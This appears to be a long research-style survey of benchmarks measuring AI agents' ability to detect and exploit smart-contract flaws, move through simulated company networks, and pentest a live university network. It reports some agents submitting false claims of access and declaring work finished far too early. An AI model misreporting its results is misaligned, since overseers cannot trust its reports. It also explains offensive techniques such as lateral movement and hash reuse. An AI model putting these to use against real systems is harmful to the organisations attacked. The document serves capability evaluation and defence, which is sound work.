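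In the original results, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72.2% of the flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the same model scored 41.5% on patching and that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%. OpenAI has since cut the benchmark from 120 flaws to 117 and revised GPT-5.3-Codex's exploitation score to 71.0%. GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 33.3%.

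Agents did much better at exploitation, and OpenAI's explanation is similar to Heelan's. The goal is explicit, so the agent keeps trying until it has drained the funds. In detection, agents sometimes stop after finding one flaw because nothing indicates how many are left.

But the detection scores cover all 120 flaws, while the exploitation scores cover a selection of 24, which may have been easier. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran both tasks with more models in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. Each range in the table covers different settings of the same model, such as how long it may reason.

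| Model | Detecting | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7–27.5% | 41.4–49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.2–28.3% | 16.7–37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0–37.5% | 20.8–32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |

Of the 15 set-ups tested on both tasks, 11 scored higher at exploiting flaws than at detecting them. The individual scores are not very reliable. GPT-5.3-Codex scored at most 49.7% here, compared with 72.2% in OpenAI's test, and most set-ups had only one attempt at each task. Peng and colleagues also accessed the models through an intermediary, which may not have served exactly the same versions.

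OpenAI's experiment with hints is more informative because it compares agents on the same flaws. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that a hint about the broken mechanism raised GPT-5.3-Codex's patching score to 93.9%, more than double its score without the hint. Its exploitation score rose only to 73.8%. Without the hint, the agent often failed to find the flaw when patching but mostly found it when exploiting, perhaps because it could test each suspicion against the balance. Selecting easier flaws could produce the same pattern, though, and GPT-5.2 gained more from a similar hint, which raised its exploitation score from 62.5% to 76.4%.

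A balance is also less likely to be wrong than a list of answers. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed some of EVMbench's newer flaws and judged that at least four of those labelled "high severity" can't be exploited. One supposed theft relied on a subtraction producing a huge number when the result fell below zero, but contracts written in that version of the language cancel the transaction instead. An agent that correctly called this code safe would lose points for detection. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but its objections are specific enough for others to test.

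### A second comparison, with a check for patches

CyberChainBench also scores the three tasks, using past attacks recreated on copies of the real blockchains. The exploitation score is the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's, averaged over 200 attacks.

| Model | Detecting | Exploiting | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 43.3% | 19.1% |
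| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 37.4% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.8% | 24.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% or 24.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.1% |

(Huang and colleagues give two patching scores for GPT-5.2. The lower one fits their statement that GPT-5.5 did best.)

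Seven of the ten models do better at exploiting flaws than at detecting them, but the comparison favours exploitation because the agent is told the type of flaw and the function that contains it. In the detection task, it must name both exactly. The most common mistake was to call an accounting error a price manipulation, but an attacker who mislabelled the flaw this way could still steal the money.

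The patching scores suggest that a task with an automatic check can still be hard if few solutions would pass. Patching was the hardest task for almost every model, even though agents had a record of the original attack and could test their patches as often as they liked within the 30 minutes. A patch has to stop the attack and still let every recorded legitimate transaction through, whereas an exploit needs only one way to get the money out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but almost all of the patches also blocked ordinary users.

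The amount of profit could in principle guide the search, since a balance, unlike a crash, can be larger or smaller. Huang and colleagues found that agents typically spent many steps at zero profit, then went from a first small gain to the full amount within a few steps. The balance helped them enlarge a theft that already worked, but gave them little direction before then.

### Agents that had the check and still failed

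Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that happened after mid-February 2026, when all the models they tested were already public. Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the grader could score. Five models then tried to exploit the contracts on a private copy of the blockchain, with up to six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after repeated failures, or couldn't put together the necessary sequence of loans, approvals and trades.

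This reverses EVMbench's order and is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were also new to it. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. SCONE-bench allows eight attempts and supplies capital, details of the relevant exchanges and a tool that finds the best route for trading one token for another, while Peng's agents had to prepare their own tokens. In May, Cheng and colleagues showed that a stronger model can exploit new contracts under SCONE-bench's conditions, but their result doesn't show how it would do under Peng's.

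Another test kept the check the same and changed what the agent knew. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, the investment firm a16z crypto tested GPT-5.4 on 20 past price manipulations and counted any profit above $100 as a success. According to ChainCatcher (2026), the agent succeeded in 10% of the cases at first and in 70% after the researchers added structured knowledge from real attacks. If some of that knowledge came from the same 20 attacks, the 70% is too high. Even so, the agent could already check its balance before it had that knowledge, and in the failed cases it had generally found the flaw but couldn't build the attack.

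### Other differences from web applications

Opus 4.5 scored 65% on new contracts, compared with 27% for AnonVul's best agent when it had source code, but the balance check is only one of several possible reasons for the gap. SCONE-bench also gave agents eight attempts instead of one, three times as long for each attempt, and credit for any flaw that made money.

Contracts are also short. Bartoletti and colleagues wrote five for their experiments, and the largest, a simplified lending service, averages 303 lines, less than a thousandth the length of a typical CyberGym project. Real contracts are often longer and depend on one another, but an agent can usually read all the relevant code.

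Public source code is a weaker explanation. It was available for 79% of the contracts in CyberChainBench, but it raised the best agent's score in AnonVul by only seven points.

The record of past attacks probably matters more. DeFiHackLabs, the public collection that SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench both draw on, holds 690 attacks that anyone can rerun. Many contracts offer the same few services, such as lending or exchanging tokens, so a model that has read about one theft may recognise a similar flaw elsewhere. A company's own web application has no such public history. In CyberChainBench, Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on older attacks to 20.9% on those from 2025 onwards, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. This suggests that memory helps more with identifying a flaw than with exploiting it. The real effect could be larger, because some attacks counted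 as new may have been in the models' training data. Huang and colleagues treat everything from 2025 onwards as new to every model, but OpenZeppelin dates the end of Opus 4.6's training data to May 2025 and GPT-5.2's to August.

The choice of contracts also favours the check, because SCONE-bench includes only contracts that somebody had already exploited for money. The balance can therefore detect at least one flaw in each. AnonVul's flaws did not have to meet that condition. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same contracts twice, once with a private copy to test on and once with only the code to read. Until someone runs it, the results for contracts show that agents can find and exploit logic flaws when they have a good check, but not how much of that success is due to the check.

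### Damage that leaves the balance unchanged

Some flaws harm a contract's users without enriching anyone. For example, a mistake in the withdrawal function can permanently freeze everyone's money. An attacker who triggers it gains no money, so SCONE-bench's grader would record a failure. Bartoletti and colleagues treat the absence of frozen funds as a separate property to verify, which holds if some sequence of transactions can always get the money out.

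Stolen voting rights are harder to detect with a balance check. The holders of some tokens vote on how a contract spends its money or who may change its code. An attacker who gains a majority controls the funds but might not take any until a vote passes days later, so a check run right after the attack would miss the theft. CyberChainBench leaves out such attacks because its source reproduces each incident in a single test.

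An evaluator could write a check for either case, for instance by trying a withdrawal or counting the attacker's votes. But somebody first has to decide that withdrawals must always be possible, or that this user shouldn't hold those votes, which is the same problem as with AnonVul. Language models can help once a person has stated the rule. Bartoletti and colleagues gave GPT-5 properties in plain English and asked whether each contract satisfied them. The model's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was above 86% for all five types of contract. This is useful for an auditor, but the verdict is still a model's judgment and can be wrong in a way that a comparison of two balances can't.

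## Moving through a simulated company network: The Last Ones and Zero Energy

An intruder in a company's network can make many small checks, but none of them covers the whole attack. This differs from theft from a smart contract, where the attacker can tell whether the whole attack worked by checking the balance.

Lateral movement usually begins on one ordinary computer, such as a receptionist's. The intruder looks for other machines, tries to get into them, and tries to gain control of more powerful accounts. Checking whether each step worked takes seconds and needs no human judgment. A connection attempt shows whether another machine answers, a login attempt shows whether a stolen password works, and opening a file that only administrators can read confirms that the intruder has administrator rights.

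The errors in these checks are mostly false negatives. A firewall may discard a request, making a machine seem not to exist, and a correct password may fail because its owner isn't allowed to use that machine. The intruder then has to try again on the target itself. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, and failed logins usually leave a record.

Attackers can do one part of the work, guessing passwords, offline. Computers usually store a password as a hash, a fixed-length string that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. An attacker who has copied a hash can compute the hashes of millions of guesses on their own machine and check whether any of them matches. The company can't observe this search, but a long random password defeats it.

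None of these signals shows whether a machine leads towards the goal. Suppose every machine the intruder takes over gives access to three new ones, and the data they want is four moves away, on one of 81 machines. If a check showed which of the three machines was on the right route, the intruder would take over at most 12 machines, three for each move. With only the local checks, they may have to take over all 120 (3 + 9 + 27 + 81), because even the logins that lead to dead ends will succeed. Real networks are easier to search because several routes often lead to the same place, and the name of a machine or the rights of an account may hint at its importance, although a hint doesn't confirm the intruder's guess.

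### Incalmo: models that needed ready-made actions

Researchers call a map of these routes an attack graph. Each point on it is a state the attacker can reach, such as having access to the web server, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, drew such graphs by hand for ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network copies the layout and weaknesses of the credit agency Equifax's network, as described in a public report on its data breach. The attacker has to copy data from 48 databases in this network, and its graph has 246 states. The evaluators could use the graph to see how far an attack had progressed, but the attacking model didn't have it.

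The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro five attempts at each network, and the models wrote their own commands. No model achieved all the goals in any network. Only Sonnet 3.7 had partial success, copying 11 of 25 files in a network where each machine held the password to another one. In that network, a successful login was also progress toward the goal, so the model had less need for the missing check on whether it was moving in the right direction.

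Singer and colleagues found two kinds of failure. The models often issued commands that could not have led to any useful state. When they chose a sensible command, they often got the details wrong, for instance by scanning with the wrong settings, and the steps that depended on it then failed. A faulty scan that finds nothing is especially misleading, because the agent may proceed as if there is nothing to find.

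The researchers therefore put a layer of software called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model chose from a short list of actions, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and specialised agents turned each choice into working commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of the goals in nine of the ten networks. Even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 achieved all the goals in five, so the layer mattered more than the size of the model. Incalmo prevented most of the faulty commands and gave the models fewer irrelevant ones to choose from, but the models still had to decide where to go next.

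In 2026, newer models completed long attacks on simulated networks other than the ones Singer and colleagues had used. In the hardest of these tests, the models built or repaired some of their own tools. Singer and colleagues had not expected incremental updates to the models they tested to fundamentally change their results.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built those networks. The first, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover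 initial access.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

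AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish this range too.

The last column of the table gives the true success rates that would be compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

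| Range | Model | Runs finished | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap so much that the results on The Last Ones alone can't show that the newer version was better. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

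The averages roughly indicate where runs failed. If three of Mythos Preview's ten runs in April completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, a model that finished 30% of its runs would have averaged only about 12 steps in the others. This suggests the model handled most steps well and got stuck at a few hard ones, though ten runs are weak evidence. AISI also found that the model kept making progress up to the token limit, so some unfinished runs might have succeeded with a higher limit.

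Weaker models got stuck earlier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for that step or because it can't plan and carry out such a long task. A missing check could also be a cause, since an agent that can't tell whether it has failed at the right step or taken a wrong turn doesn't know whether to try again or go elsewhere.

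Cheap models can't necessarily make up for this with more runs. A full run cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, while a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at the developer's prices. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

The design of The Last Ones also helps an agent judge whether it is heading in the right direction. AISI arranged the network's weaknesses in a chain, each opening the way to the next, so an agent that finds one has probably found part of the route. This is less likely in a real company, where most weaknesses don't lead toward an attacker's goal.

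The network had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms on a defended network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

### Zero Energy: no planted route and one final check

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had no planted route. It was built to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network that security specialists have reviewed, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. Its review found no complete route to the goal,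 according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The fictional company does commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network in three parts, for office work, administration and research. Each part has its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a separate computer. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software.

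The model began on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password for any of the three parts. It had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part without any hints. Windows accepts such a hash as proof of identity in some situations, so whoever has it may be able to act as that administrator.

The hash works very well as an evaluator's check because it has 2^128 possible values, too many for a model to guess, and comparing two strings takes no judgment. But a model gets no credit for coming close, and a matching hash doesn't show how the model obtained it, just as ExploitGym's flag doesn't show which bug an agent used.

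AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its release in mid-November, and the older GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Compatible success rates | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
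| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even if that run counted as a failure, 11 successes in 12 would imply a true success rate of at least 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed per run on The Last Ones.

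These success rates come from twelve runs on one network, Zero Energy, so they don't measure how many other hardened networks the model could break into.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had kept raising its forecasts of AI cyber capabilities during the year, but that the models still progressed faster than it forecast.

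The two Astra models treated the hardened network as a research problem, drawing on their knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had seen no such behaviour in its earlier ranges. This may be partly because those ranges didn't require it, since a model can often exploit a planted weakness with a known method.

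### A mistake in the router and no security team

The models began in a better position than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router in the range let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services, and even the servers that manage the accounts, without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI called this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test in effect began after an intruder had already got in.

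This matters more for lateral movement than for initial access, which The Last Ones also leaves out. The difficult part of lateral movement is finding which machines lead towards the goal. In Active Directory, the account servers hold the password hashes, so a model that can contact those servers from the start doesn't have to search for them and has fewer machines to get through first. Much of the remaining work was attacking well-protected services, which is more like finding vulnerabilities and building exploits than lateral movement. Zero Energy is therefore weaker evidence about finding a route through a network than "no planted route" suggests.

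The mistake probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, because Sol presumably faced the same router. It is also realistic, since AISI's own review missed it and administrators of real networks make similar errors. But the runs can't show how the models would have done against the network as AISI designed it. For the next version, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strictly and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

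Another large caveat is that neither people nor an AI system responded to incidents, although security software ran automatically. A model could retry failed attempts for 15 hours, as long as the software didn't block it. The result therefore provides no evidence that the models could avoid detection by a security team. Defended ranges test that more directly.

AISI had also switched off some of Windows's protections because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. One was Credential Guard, which keeps passwords and hashes in a separate area of memory where even an administrator of the machine can't easily read them. Stealing other accounts along the way might have been harder with it on. The final step might not have been, because Credential Guard doesn't protect the copies on the account servers. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so some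 flaws that Microsoft had already fixed may still have been open when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

The size and type of the network could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security. A real network would have more machines to search and other kinds of defence, but it would also have employees who make mistakes and forgotten old systems, which the range lacked.

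The goal was also narrow, since a criminal with an administrator's hash would still have to find and copy out the valuable data, or do whatever else they came for. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were turned off, so the results don't apply to the publicly available versions of the models.

Other conditions limited the models. AISI had disconnected the range from the internet, so the models couldn't look up documentation or download tools. No human advised them, so the test didn't measure how much a model and a skilled attacker could achieve together. AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget might improve on these results, which it treats as a lower limit on what the models can do.

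### The NCSC's interpretation

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He called the result a significant step up but, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, warned against reading it as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

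Based on that comparison, Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. Zero Energy is only indirect evidence for this. A model that can get through a well-protected network can plausibly get through some badly protected ones, but a real company may have a feature the range lacked, such as a person who reads the alerts. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

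Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, because AISI has found that they lag the best models by four to six months. The forecast depends on that lag staying roughly constant. In July, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months but cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the most recent at the time.

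His advice to organisations is mostly familiar. He recommends taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### How models get to a distant check

Zero Energy had one official check, at the end of an attack that typically took 15 hours or more. A model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would have been very unlikely if that check had been its only source of feedback on its progress.

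The ten-step calculation also applies to this longer task. With 30 steps and a 90% chance of success at each, a model that can't notice a failed step completes only 4% of its runs. A model that notices every failure and retries once completes 74%, the lowest rate compatible with 12 successes in 12 attempts. The number of steps is invented, because nobody planned a route through Zero Energy. But such consistent success on such a long task is good evidence that the Astra models could tell when something had gone wrong and recover.

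The network provided some of these intermediate checks by accepting or refusing logins, but the models had to devise others. To test a hypothesis about how a protected service handles an unusual request, a model had to think of a request that would produce one reply if the hypothesis was right and another if it was wrong. AnonVul's agents often failed at this, either because they hadn't worked out the rule to test or because they didn't finish the test. The models in Zero Energy had an advantage because AISI had told them exactly what to obtain. They were also newer than the six models in AnonVul's main test.

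The same calculation is a reason not to read too much into Sol's failure. A model that completes 4% of its runs would probably fail every run in a small test, yet one well-judged retry per step would raise its completion rate to 74%. The Last Ones would have shown how many steps Sol completed, but in Zero Energy a run that almost succeeds ends without the hash, just like a run that achieves nothing. The jump from no successes to complete success may therefore reflect a much smaller improvement in the underlying skills.

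The result still counts against the prediction that models should improve at lateral movement well after they improve at building exploits. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing five months later, solved a much harder network. Over roughly the same period, the best ExploitBench result rose from completed exploits for 18 of 41 bugs to a perfect score. Progress inside simulated networks was not obviously slower, even though nothing in Zero Energy confirmed that a model was getting closer to the hash.

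But Zero Energy tests only one of the prediction's two parts. It suggests that a capable model can make up for missing intermediate checks by creating its own. It doesn't test the other part, that intruders have to search on the real target, where a failure may end the attack. In Zero Energy, a failed experiment used some time and a few tokens, almost as if the model had been working on a private copy. If each failure had carried even a small risk of alerting someone, the models' habit of experimenting could have become a weakness. With a 2% risk per failure, for example, an agent that fails 50 times has only a 36% chance of remaining unnoticed.

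Simulated networks may also explain part of the progress. A developer can build one, hide a secret at the end of it, and reward a model for every attack that retrieves the secret. This reward is as reliable as one for crashing a program. By Wei's rule, lateral movement without defenders should therefore be fairly easy to train, even though a real intruder never gets such an automatic check. Building a network takes more work than collecting old bugs, as AISI's five months on Zero Energy suggest, but a developer can reuse the network for thousands of runs.

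## Reconnaissance and reported success in live networks: a university test and the GTG-1002 campaign

The designers of a cyber range know every machine in it, while an attacker who faces a real organisation has to compile a list of machines through reconnaissance. The attacker needs to know whether each piece of information is true and whether anything important is missing, but only the first question has a good success check.

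An attacker who believes that a company's machine runs an outdated web server can connect to the machine and see whether a web server answers and which version it reports. The check takes seconds, but monitoring software may record the connection.

The result of a check can also go out of date. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies of AI agents in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to the review, most failures in lateral movement happen because agents rely on an outdated picture of the network, with passwords or routes that no longer work. An attacker can avoid this by checking again before each step, but each check gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

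A target can also give false answers. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed a program between AI agents and a deliberately vulnerable practice web shop. In half of the 450 runs, the program changed some of the shop's replies before the agent saw them. In one task, the agent's attack on the shop's database worked, but the altered reply reported a failure. Agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching honest runs, and none of the five models produced a properly supported report of the flaw, even though there was still another way to confirm it. In another task, the program removed the evidence only once, and a later login brought it back. When agents obtained that evidence, they used it in a supported report in 44 of 45 runs. Repeating a probe therefore helps when a target occasionally gives a wrong answer, but not when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

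### Knowing what is missing

No probe can confirm that a map of a network is complete. If a scan finds nothing new, there may be nothing left to find, or the remaining machines may not have responded.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes one substitute. The agent keeps a map of the machines, services and programs it has found, with a probability attached to each. It measures its uncertainty about an item as entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer. With logarithms to base 2, a fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit, while a fact that is 99% certain has 0.08 bits. The agent keeps observing while entropy is high, because it then expects to gain more from observing than from attacking. This is a sensible way to handle doubts about things on the map, but a machine the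 agent has never detected isn't on the map and so adds nothing to the entropy.

Evaluators have the same difficulty when they use realistic targets. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) listed 108 known vulnerabilities in three practice applications and counted how many of these the AI agents reported. They warn that such a list is rarely complete, so a report that matches nothing on it could be a false alarm or a real flaw that the experts missed. Somebody has to review these reports and update the list.

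No agent in the test reported all the known flaws in one run. When Strix, an open-source testing agent, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, combining three runs nearly doubled the share of flaws it found, and few of the extra reports were false. PentAGI, another agent using the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its combined score was lower than its average for a single run. Repeating the search partly solves the completeness problem, but only for an agent that can recognise its own false alarms.

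A contest doesn't have this problem because the organisers wrote the list of challenges, so teams can count how many they have left to solve. At NeuroGrid, a hacking competition in November 2025, one human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

The attacker also has to judge which target is worth attacking. A server called "backup" might hold copies of all the company's data or just old test files, and the attacker finds out only after getting in. But an attacker who steals something useful from one server doesn't learn what the others would have yielded, and one who fails may have picked a good target and had bad luck. An agent can search for a flaw thousands of times on a private copy, but it gets very little feedback for improving its choice of targets.

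### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), by a team led by Stanford University, is the most detailed public comparison of AI agents and people on a live network. The researchers tested both on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Seven subnetworks were open to the internet, and the other five required a connection through the university's private network. The researchers had not added or removed any machines.

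The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities for at least ten hours, spread over up to four days. The AI agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built for long tasks. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only GPT-5, while the other used several supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the detailed work. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each version's 16-hour run.

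The researchers and the university's IT staff judged the reports because there was no planted secret to confirm a finding. They scored each real vulnerability by its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 (97%) | 25.4 to 111.4 each |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
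| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking somewhat favors the agents because the scoring formula has no penalty for false reports. In a real attack or a paid test, somebody has to spend time on each false report.

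Across its two versions, ARTEMIS submitted six reports that the reviewers judged false and one that duplicated another report. Three of the false reports claimed access that the agent didn't have, for instance with a default password or a password reused on several systems. ARTEMIS had rated two of these as critical and the third as high. Lin and colleagues explain that such a mistake can happen because some servers responded to a failed login by sending the agent back to the login page with a code meaning "OK". The code meant that the page had loaded, but ARTEMIS interpreted it as a successful login. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login form again.

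These mistakes are a bigger problem in live networks because of the networks' size. Suppose an agent tries a default password on 8,000 machines, ten of which accept it, and misreads one failed login in 200 as a success. It will report the ten real successes along with about 40 false ones. On a test range with 20 machines, the same agent would probably make no such mistake, and its testers might conclude that its reports were reliable.

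### What people and agents missed

The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities. The two most productive people found 13 each, about a quarter of the total. Eight people found the same way to take control of Windows machines, and six found the same default password on a server's management page. Most of the other vulnerabilities were found by only one or two people, and the totals imply that about 40 of the 49 were each found by only one person.

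These numbers allow a rough estimate of how incomplete the search was. Under a rule from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next find will be new is roughly the share of finds so far that have occurred only once. Here that is about 40 of the 69 valid reports, or 58%. After ten professionals had searched the network, a valid finding from an eleventh would still have had a better than even chance of being new. The figure is approximate because the rule treats finds as random draws, and the rule can't account for flaws that everybody's methods miss. For example, all the professionals missed an old server with a default password because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS got in because it doesn't depend on a normal browser.

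ARTEMIS missed a flaw that eight professionals had found in the Windows machines. Exploiting it required using a graphical interface, which the agent handled badly. ARTEMIS instead reported minor faults in the same product and moved on.

Lin and colleagues then chose four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints, from detailed ones to just the machine's name. It found each of the four at least once, so it was able to exploit them. With little guidance, it usually found a less serious flaw and stopped searching that machine. The researchers conclude that its main weakness was in recognising what to pursue. This is a small example of the completeness problem, since finding one flaw doesn't show whether the machine has a worse one.

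Some of the other agents stopped far too early. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours, though most of the vulnerabilities were still undiscovered. ARTEMIS also sometimes concludes that it has found enough, but its software then summarises the work so far and starts a new session, so the search continues until time runs out.

Each agent configuration in the experiment ran only once, and the sample is too small for reliable statistical comparisons. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show who would have gone unnoticed. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

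### Why range scores transfer badly

On Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent solved 45.9%, both using GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. Planning a long search and keeping track of results mattered much more there than in short exercises with one known goal.

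Incalmo, the layer of ready-made actions that helped models through simulated networks, is a more extreme case. Markovic reports that it reached the target in 37 of 40 laboratory environments. It found nothing on the university network because its fixed plan of tasks left it stuck at the start of reconnaissance. A fixed plan works when the agent's designers and the network's designers have similar ideas about what a network contains.

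Researchers have had few chances to notice such problems. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 test environments for AI attackers and found that all but two had the agent attack single machines. An agent given its target's address can skip most of the reconnaissance. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) adds that the defences in capture-the-flag exercises differ from those of a working company, where the rules about which machines may communicate can change during an attack.

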